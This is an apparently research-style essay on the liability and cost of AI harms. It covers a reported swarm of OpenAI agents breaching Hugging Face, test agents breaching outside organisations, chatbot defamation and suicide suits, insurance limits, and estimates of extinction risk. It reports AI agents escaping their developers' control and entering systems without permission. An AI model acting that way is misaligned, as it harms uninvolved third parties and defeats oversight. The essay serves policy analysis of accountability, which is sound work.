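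OpenAI was hurt too. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledged that the models had compromised parts of its internal research systems, but said the incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked. OpenAI presumably meant its own customers' data, since the five datasets belonged to Hugging Face's customers. The breach was therefore almost purely a non-product accident.

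Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power, rather than cash, to build better defences, and for a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. A week later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that talks were going well and that he did not want to sue, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He said the company, with about 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the desire for a long court fight with a leading AI developer.

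Coase's conditions for a private bargain rarely hold better than they did here. The two main parties knew who each other were, and the harm had already happened. But a victim that rules out a lawsuit can only ask for compensation. The sum was also not an estimate of the damage, and OpenAI, with revenue of $40 billion a year, takes in more than $100 million every day.

Nvidia, the chip maker, bought Hugging Face in September, so Hugging Face now has the money for a lawsuit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable when their systems go rogue. But Nvidia sells to AI developers, including OpenAI, which gives it a reason to settle quietly. Hugging Face still had not sued at the end of September, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*.

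Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, asking the court to ban the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It sought its legal costs but no damages. Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face* reports that the group claims it was itself harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

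On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. His case in effect concerns an unpriced harm. The public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Bonta also blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. The race models predict this behaviour, but it remains an allegation. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. If every lab has found it, the cause could be the race between them or the difficulty of controlling the technology.

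The state wants court orders, restitution, the profits from the practices it complains of, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents in about 80 incidents. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Bonta also claims that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices, so the court could reach a far larger sum by counting misled customers instead. None of this would do much for the owners of the five datasets, who mainly lost their privacy, because penalties go to the government and restitution returns money or property that a company obtained improperly.

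OpenAI has borne some costs without a court order. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost in the millions of dollars within weeks. By the end of September OpenAI had also slowed its development work and held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, and these delays probably cost it much more. Losing time to competitors penalizes a developer for its accident, much as a shutdown penalizes a reactor's owner. But OpenAI decides for itself how long to wait, and the victims get nothing from the delay.

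### Organisations that other tests reached

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic checked its own tests. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for checking. The dates also show that a breach can go unattributed for months when the developer does not know about it, and victims cannot claim compensation without knowing who caused the damage.

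In September OpenAI also said that one of its products had broken into an Australian government system. *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* in The Indian Express reports that the company apologised at the end of the month and promised to do better. An apology is a small burden for a developer, but a government has more ways than a start-up to demand more.

The US government responded with a threat. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had just set up, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and to remedy "any and all harm", but it did not specify what would happen to a developer that refused. This followed another disclosure by Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

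### False statements about people who never asked

Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. They are sometimes wrong about real people, who can be harmed even if they have never used the feature. The table lists three claims. No court has yet ruled that Google must pay.

| Who sued | What the summaries falsely reported | Loss claimed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
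| Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota | The state had sued it | $24.7 million in 2024 | In January 2026 a judge ruled that Google had asked too late to move the case to federal court |
| James Keene, an author in the United States | He was serving a life sentence | Damage to his name | In September 2026 a judge let part of the case go ahead |
| Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler | He was a convicted sex offender | At least $1.5 million, after a cancelled concert | He filed the claim in February 2026 |

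Wolf River noticed the problem when an unusual number of customers cancelled. According to Bensinger in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, they told its sales staff that they had read about a settlement with the state over deceptive sales practices. No such case existed. The homeowners who cancelled could hire another installer, and Google kept its users, so Wolf River bore almost the whole loss. The size of that loss is uncertain. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) mentions hundreds of thousands of dollars in lost contracts, whereas The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains that the $24.7 million figure comes from a letter the company served on Google with its complaint. Ten months after that letter, the two sides were still arguing about which court should hear the case.

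Bensinger counted at least six American suits of this kind in two years. In one of the earliest, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The court dismissed the case, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and had quickly found that it was false.

In several of the suits, the plaintiffs say that the company kept publishing the falsehood after they reported it. Keene alleges that Google's errors about him continued until late September 2026, long after he had complained, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Continued publication after a complaint may be what a plaintiff needs to show fault. If courts hold a developer responsible only from the day it hears of an error, the victim bears any damage done before then, and the developer has less reason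 to prevent errors than to correct them.

MacIsaac argues that Google should owe as much as it would if a human spokesperson had made the accusation. His claim, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, treats the summary as a badly designed product. A Munich court has taken a partly similar view. In 2026 it ordered Google to stop repeating certain false claims in its summaries and held that an algorithm's statements lack the free-speech protection that a person's opinions may have, according to Security Management. Google said it would appeal. The order is only a preliminary injunction, as PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* notes, so it stops the harm for now but compensates nobody.

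Images can do the same kind of damage as text. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman alleges that users of an AI chatbot had it alter photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She is suing the company that made the chatbot but not the users, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). By her account, she was never a customer, and the customers had no reason to complain because the chatbot did what they asked.

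### People hurt by a chatbot's user

Victims of violence have a harder time holding an AI company liable, because somebody else committed the crime. In September 2026 the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI over a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that the company failed to alert the police to threats made on its platform, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*. In December 2025 the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her.

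Earlier cases about social media offer these claimants little comfort. Loughran and Jones, in *Artificial intelligence on trial*, describe a New York appeal court's decision on the 2022 killings at a grocery store in Buffalo. Relatives of the victims argued that social media companies had steered the gunman towards racist material and got him addicted, but the court held that the companies were immune. A North Carolina court, however, let the state pursue TikTok for allegedly designing an app that addicts children. The children had used the product and the Buffalo victims had not, but the legal arguments also differed, so the two rulings are not enough to show that courts favour victims who were users.

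### Users and their families

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs a service where people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. She alleged that the chatbots were responsible for her teenage son's suicide. It was the first suit to blame a chatbot for a person's death. The judge refused the companies' request to dismiss the case, and in January 2026 they agreed to settle without publishing the terms.

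The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in 2025 over his suicide. In March 2026 a father sued Google over his son's death, and Google replied that its chatbot had directed the son to crisis support.

In the Raine case, state governments had power over OpenAI outside the courtroom because the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to review its plan to change its corporate structure. In September 2025 the two attorneys general sent its board a joint letter about children's safety, and California's, Rob Bonta, urged the company to check its users' ages, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A developer that needs a regulator's goodwill for a deal worth billions has a strong reason to listen, but other developers may not need it.

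In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). By November, at least eight states had sued, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaints mostly allege that ChatGPT harmed its users, including children, or gave them dangerous medical advice, but they also include allegations that it coached users on hurting or killing other people.

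Florida's main claim is that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The state's consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. If a court found that OpenAI had wilfully misled 100,000 Floridians and counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. Because OpenAI has millions of customers, penalties per violation can make harming them very expensive. A breach of one outside firm produces far fewer violations, however much damage it does.

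### Authors who won $1.5 billion

By far the largest known payment went to outsiders. Anthropic had built a library of books, many of them pirated copies, to train its Claude models. The authors sued, and on 20 July 2026 a federal court approved a settlement of $1.5 billion, 15 times the amount Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for.

Copyright gives authors advantages that most other third parties lack. The list of pirated books showed whose work Anthropic had copied, and a class action let the owners sue together instead of each paying a lawyer over one book. American law also lets the owner of a registered work claim damages without proving a loss, from $750 to $30,000 for most infringements and up to $150,000 for a wilful one. With hundreds of thousands of books at stake, Anthropic could have lost far more at trial than it paid.

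The payment arose from keeping pirated books, which was only part of what authors had complained about. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that the judge had already ruled that training the models on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Under the ruling, an author whose sales fall because a model now writes similar books gets nothing for that loss. A developer that buys one lawful copy of each book can avoid such a payment and still have the same effect on authors' incomes.

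### What American law makes a developer pay

The United States has no general statute on who pays for harm done by AI. Most claims fall under tort law, which lets people sue for injuries and varies from state to state. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Their position has unusually broad support. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has written that AI is not exempt from existing laws.

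Lawyers are less sure what those laws require. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Eastland it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. A business that deploys a model may also be at fault. Courts already divide blame after car crashes, but they have few precedents for dividing it over an agent. The communication scholar Martin Hilbert proposes tracing five layers of human choice, from the goal a developer sets to the monitoring after release, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. His scheme would help a court organise the evidence, but not decide how much each party owes.

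It also matters whether a chatbot is a product, because the maker of a defective product can face strict liability, whereas a service provider usually owes damages only for negligence. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service. The judge let the product claim proceed because Garcia objected to design features, such as missing age checks, rather than to the ideas in the conversations. The judge also let the claim against Google proceed, on the theory that Google had supplied the underlying language model as a component of the product. If other courts agree, a frontier developer could owe damages for harm done through another company's app. But the case settled before any higher court could review these rulings, so other judges are free to disagree.

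Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that others supplied, and it determined the outcome of the Buffalo case. AI defendants have generally not relied on it, probably because a chatbot writes its own answers, according to Loughran and Jones. It might still apply where an AI system only passes on what users wrote.

American courts usually refuse negligence damages to people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local shops lost their customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the shops could not sue the gas company for those losses. If an AI agent shut down a payment system for a week, most of the businesses that lost sales could also be unable to sue for their losses.

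Even when the law allows a claim, it may come too late to influence anyone. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent oversight of AI, describes a developer whose model ends up in a self-driving car. A jury might have to decide ten years later which precautions had been reasonable when the company built the model, so the prospect of a trial gives the engineers little guidance today.

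Hansen's *AI on Trial* describes Freedman's remedy, a partial shield against negligence claims. Private bodies would certify developers that met a high standard of care, and a certified developer could use that as a defence. This would give firms a clear target, but, like any negligence rule, it would leave victims with the cost of accidents that happen despite the certificate. If developers chose their certifiers, the certifiers might be as lenient as New York's garages.

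Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish how the tools work. A patient hurt by a wrong diagnosis could sue the doctor but perhaps not the developer. The AI LEAD Act, also introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to developers and would also make deployers liable if they misuse a system.

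### Fines for frontier developers, and Europe's new directive

States enforce their frontier AI laws through fines. California's law, in force since January 2026, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, for example for breaking their own published safety plans or failing to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

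California's law is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A $1 million fine that is sure to be imposed equals the expected harm from a violation that adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster, or only a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 billion one. The fines can still make developers file reports, which may lead to lawsuits or stricter rules that cost much more. But the fines are too small to serve as a charge for the risk itself, and they do not grow with the harm.

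The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not negligence. A judge can presume the defect or the link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The earlier directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical defects at 70 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) or more, but the new one does not.

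The directive helps third parties by giving bystanders the same rights as buyers. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they did not use for work. Hugging Face and Wolf River could not have claimed under it because they are companies, and MacIsaac could not have claimed for damage to his reputation.

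A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of those not covered by making it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused the harm and to obtain the company's records. The European Commission dropped it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for defamation, discrimination or purely financial loss therefore still depend on each country's law, as they did in Munich.

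### Have strangers fared worse than users?

Outsiders have recovered more money than users because of authors' $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Apart from copyright cases, users have done better. One family won a ruling that its claim about a defective chatbot could proceed, and then reached a settlement. Outsiders have won a temporary order in Munich and permission to pursue part of a defamation claim in Illinois. No damages suit has been reported from the people whose data OpenAI's agents reached.

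Part of that lead is due to timing. Garcia sued 21 months before the breach of Hugging Face, and suits over the breach may catch up. A child's death also moves juries, legislators and journalists more than a lost contract does, whoever the victim was. Hugging Face, the victim with the clearest case against a developer, chose not to sue, for its own reasons. Unlike most other outsiders, the authors had suffered a wrong that the law already recognised and put a fixed price on. As in the industry studies, the internalised share mattered more than whether the victim was a stranger.

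We can learn much less from the record about the effects of competition, because every frontier developer has rivals and there is none without them for comparison. The closest thing to evidence is Bonta's allegation about OpenAI's culture, which comes from the company's opponent in a lawsuit.

Lawsuits are also a poor guide to what happens to people who never sue. Suppose that AI systems hurt 1,000 users and 1,000 strangers equally badly. The users know which company they dealt with, so 100 of them sue and 40 are paid. Most of the strangers never find out what hurt them, so only 10 sue, but those 10 have strong evidence and 6 are paid. Only 0.6 per cent of the injured strangers receive anything, compared with 4 per cent of the injured users, but court records would make the strangers look better off because 60 per cent of their suits succeed, against 40 per cent for users.

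Public reports of incidents have the same defect. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted about 80 incidents to investigators. It had disclosed only 27 of them to the public. If he is right, a researcher who relied on the company's announcements would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents, though many of those may have harmed nobody.

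## Calculations: how much catastrophic AI risk stays outside the developer

A catastrophe could cost a thousand times as much as the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors, and no court has ever divided up such a loss, so the share that would return to the developer is a matter for arithmetic. It is the product of three quantities:

internalised share = chance of being held liable × share of the harm the law compensates × share of the damages victims can collect

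Suppose a developer has a 50 per cent chance of being held liable, the law compensates 60 per cent of the harm, and the developer could pay at most $200 billion. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the two percentages for AI, though $200 billion is close to what one developer has.

### Proving who did it

Suppose a terrorist makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help. The terrorist is the obvious culprit but has no money. To recover damages from the chatbot's developer, the victims have to show that the chatbot made a difference, and the developer will answer that the terrorist also had textbooks, accomplices and perhaps a rival's chatbot. If the model itself did the damage, its developer may be easier to identify, as OpenAI was after the breach of Hugging Face. But that is true only if the records survive and somebody looks at them, and Anthropic did so only months after its own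 models' first breach.

A developer's incentive to be safe depends on the chance that it loses in court if it is careless, so a negligence rule that lets careful developers off doesn't weaken that incentive. Trout, whose work on insurance came up earlier, thinks developers would plausibly be liable for a large portion of the damage from a major AI catastrophe. Assuming a 50 per cent chance of losing is somewhat more cautious than that.

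### Harm that no court would price

The 60 per cent could come about like this, with invented figures for a disaster that costs $1 trillion.

| Loss | Harm, $ billion | Damages courts would award, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 deaths, at $10 million each | 400 | 160 |
| Injuries and damaged property | 400 | 400 |
| Income lost by businesses that suffered no physical damage | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

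Damages for a death usually go to the surviving family and mainly cover the support they have lost, not what the life was worth to the person who died. If that person had no close relatives, there may be nobody to claim. Larger disasters make this problem worse because they can kill whole families, leaving fewer claimants for each death. Businesses that lose money without suffering damage face the same rule that blocked claims by shops near the Los Angeles gas leak.

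Foreign victims would reduce the award further because they may have to sue in an American court that would prefer the case be heard in their own country, or win at home and then try to collect abroad. If half of the $600 billion were owed to people outside the United States, and only a quarter of their claims succeeded, the award would fall to $375 billion.

The table leaves out people not yet born. If the disaster also did $1 trillion of harm to later generations, the law would compensate $600 billion of the $2 trillion total, or 30 per cent.

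### Collecting the money

A developer that can pay $200 billion could cover all of a $20 billion loss, 20 per cent of a $1 trillion loss and 2 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. These are upper limits because they assume that the developer is certain to be held liable and that the law compensates the whole loss.

For the $1 trillion disaster, about 10 per cent of the harm returns to the developer. Courts would award $600 billion, of which the developer could pay a third, so the calculation is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.33. Multiplying 50, 60 and 20 per cent gives 6 per cent, but that counts the gaps in the law twice, because the 20 per cent is the share of the full $1 trillion that the developer could pay, not the share of the award.

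| Loss | Damages owed | Damages paid | Most that could ever return | Internalised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion | 100% | 30% |
| $1 trillion | $600 billion | $200 billion | 20% | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $6 trillion | $200 billion | 2% | 1% |
| Human extinction | Nobody left to claim | Nothing | 0% | 0% |

The developer's share of the loss stays at 30 per cent until the loss passes about $333 billion, when the damages reach $200 billion. Beyond that point the developer pays the same amount however large the loss is, so its share falls in inverse proportion to the loss.

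Improving one input at a time shows which of them matters. The last row makes all three improvements together.

| | $20 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Liability is certain | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| The law compensates every loss | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| The developer can pay $400 billion | 30% | 20% | 2% |
| All of these | 100% | 40% | 4% |

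The size of the loss matters more than anything a legislature could change. Among the other inputs, only the chance of liability matters at every loss size. Better compensation laws would greatly help the victims of a $20 billion accident, but they would do nothing to deter a $1 trillion one, because the developer would be bankrupt either way. If foreign victims won more of their cases, they would only take a larger share of the developer's $200 billion.

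A developer faces all of these dangers at once. Suppose that each year it has a 1 per cent chance of causing the $20 billion loss, a 0.1 per cent chance of the $1 trillion loss and a 0.01 per cent chance of the $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $2.2 billion a year, of which the developer would bear about 8 per cent. The smallest disaster accounts for 9 per cent of the expected harm but 35 per cent of the developer's expected cost. A developer that considered only its own costs would therefore spend too much of its safety budget on accidents it could survive. Trout thinks something like this happens in practice, with developers working hard to reduce invented facts, which put customers off, and neglecting rare disasters, but his evidence is mostly press reports of rushed testing and a survey of researchers.

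The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts get round the ceiling on what a developer can pay by adding punitive damages when an accident does a smaller harm but could have done an uninsurable one. Suppose an AI agent does $100 million of damage in an accident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. The developer could never have paid $800 billion of that, so the court would add a thousandth of the unpaid amount, or $800 million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this use of punitive damages has no precedent and may be unconstitutional, that suitable near misses may be hard to find, and that juries would guess at the odds. Developers might also find it safer to spend the money on lawyers. Any charge on a disputed risk involves guesswork, but a specialist body could probably estimate the odds better than a jury looking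 at one accident.

### Who could pay $20 billion, and who could pay more

Trout asked in 2025 whether frontier developers would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion liability. He chose that figure as his estimate of the limit of commercial insurance, after finding that even companies with several very large policies had cover only in the low tens of billions. Anthropic similarly warns in its October 2026 share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, and potentially for the whole insurance industry, to cover, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

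He found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail to pay for a $20 billion loss, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. He thought many start-ups plausibly would fail to pay, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were losing money but might be able to raise more from investors. The result surprised him because he had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. But $20 billion is small for a catastrophe, and a company with net assets of $300 billion could cover less than a third of a $1 trillion loss.

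The start-ups' finances have changed greatly since Trout wrote, when Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and ended the first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports. The share sale brought it about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private placement added $26 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). These sums total about $237 billion, not counting what the company has earned or spent since June.

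OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports about what it tells investors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives third-quarter results for both companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Money in hand | About $237 billion | Not public |
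| Value | About $1.75 trillion | Seeking $1.25 trillion |

The Financial Times put OpenAI's quarterly loss higher, at $13.5 billion (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). If a report from Radar Digital, a minor outlet, is right, OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion of a planned $20 billion by early December (*OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, 2026). A $20 billion judgment would be as large as that entire planned round.

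Replacing $200 billion with $237 billion raises the internalised share of a $1 trillion loss from 10 to 12 per cent. But victims would have to share the money with other creditors. Anthropic has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power, according to The Korea Times. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers could resell much of that capacity, but suppose they were still owed $300 billion. Victims owed $600 billion would then get two-thirds of the $237 billion, and the share of the loss that reached them, allowing for the chance of liability, would fall to 8 per cent.

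That last adjustment affects the victims but not the developer, which loses everything in either case. A company's owners can also lose much more than its cash. Trout criticises the usual judgment-proof model for looking only at present assets and ignoring future profits, which make up most of a $1.75 trillion valuation. If a disaster were certain to destroy a company worth that much, its owners would lose more than the whole cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe, but only 17.5 per cent of the cost of a $10 trillion one. By this measure, the harm that a very valuable developer does not bear comes mainly from catastrophes that cost several trillion dollars or more, and from harms nobody traces to it.

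This is not reassuring, because falling behind can also destroy the company's value. Suppose a month's delay for safety tests would cost a $1.75 trillion developer 0.2 per cent of its value, or $3.5 billion, most of which would go to its rivals. The tests would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster that would wipe the company out. They are worth $10 billion to the world but only $1.75 billion to the company, less than the delay would cost it, so the company skips them. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

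These uncertainties matter fairly little for the levy. For a $10 trillion loss, the factor (1 − s) in its formula is 0.99 on the starting figures, 0.96 with all three improvements and about 0.83 if the owners are sure to lose everything. A regulator who chose the wrong value would misstate the levy by less than a fifth, whereas estimates of the probability can differ a hundredfold.

### Would developers hold back because they would die too?

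Courts could not make a developer pay for extinction. Some people say the calculation misses the point because developers would die with everyone else. They argue that developers therefore already bear the risk, and that a company that understood it would have no reason to race. On this view, if developers are careless anyway, it must be because nobody can predict what powerful AI will do, so governments should study the danger instead of taxing it.

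Fear of death does restrain founders, but how much depends on the size of the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its six other founders own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times. That is roughly $21 billion each. The $3.5 billion delay in the example would cost a founder with an average stake $50 million, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the fortune. A purely selfish founder would surely pay that to remove a 1 in 100 chance of extinction.

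If the delay removed a 1 in 100,000 chance of everyone dying, almost nobody in the founder's place would give up $50 million for it, yet the expected toll is 80,000 deaths. If each of the world's 8 billion people would pay 50 cents to avoid the risk, they could offer $4 billion, which is more than the delay costs. They can't make that offer, for the same reasons that Coase's bargain fails for any large accident. A selfish developer would therefore avoid the largest risks but still take many that are bad for humanity as a whole.

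Developing AI faster may also benefit a developer's own health. An American of about 60 has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so someone of that age who expected AI to cure most diseases might accept a fair amount of extinction risk to get the cures a year sooner. A 20-year-old has far less to gain from earlier cures, and people not yet born would gain nothing from them but would lose their chance to live if humanity went extinct.

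The restraint weakens further when rivals are racing, because a company that withdrew would still be destroyed if another company's system killed everyone, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

These calculations assume that people are selfish, which is harsh. Askell and colleagues call the profit-seeking company a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible, since people who care about others run these companies and work in them. They also warn that treating companies as mere profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling. Conscience may matter more at a company that its founders control, or less if those founders are mistaken. Anthropic's founders will largely control the company, according to the commentator Mowshowitz's close reading of its prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

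### What developers say the risk is

Developers might also race because they think the danger is small, and Trout expects overconfidence to be common in such a young industry. But several people at AI companies have publicly described large risks. According to Trout, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. Altman has said that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent.

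Anthropic's prospectus gives the subject less prominence. It mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but Mowshowitz finds that it discusses existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger considerably. A prospectus has to warn investors about what could hurt the company, so it treats harm to the public mainly as a source of lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. It also warns that an accident at another developer could damage Anthropic, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it says little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. The existing prospectus covers the internalised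 share of the risk, and the second would cover the rest.

If people who put the danger at 10 per cent or more carry on building, neither ignorance of the danger nor fear of dying fully explains what they do. They may believe somebody else would build the systems anyway, and build them worse. Anthropic presents its own share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The people who gave these figures may also have been speaking loosely, or for effect, since a technology that could end the world sounds valuable. The figures are for the danger from AI as a whole, and none is for a single model. A founder who puts the overall danger at 20 per cent may think the company's next model adds almost nothing to it, or reduces it.

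On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to the Hindustan Times. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a narrower commitment to accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does. Both can be true if Anthropic never loses confidence in its own models while its rivals are close behind. Outsiders can't check that confidence, which is a reason to base any charge on independent experts' estimate of the risk. A developer would then pay for the danger those experts saw in its work, whether it disagreed with them or didn't care.

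## Expert forecasts: from disputed probabilities to a range of levies

To charge developers for the danger that experts see, a regulator would first need the experts to estimate its probability. Thousands have done so in surveys and tournaments over the past decade, and their estimates range from well below 1 per cent to well above half. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and the rest arises because people were answering different questions.

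Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction in the next decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent but named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments don't regulate and companies don't agree to slow down. All three figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), but each measures something different.

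### How wording moves the answer

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023, for the edition published in 2024, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

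| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so the last answer shouldn't be higher than the first. Yet its median is twice as high, probably because naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. The means are far above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very large figures.

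AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. On the first version of the question, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had doubled, but opinion probably moved less than that, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from 5 to 10 if a few of them change their answers. In 2023, somewhat under half of respondents gave 10 per cent or more on this question. A year later, 51 per cent did across all three versions. The mean rose by only about an eighth.

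The same survey shows how much a definition can matter. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but even odds of automating every occupation only by 2098, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format. Those who first saw example odds of rare events gave much lower answers.

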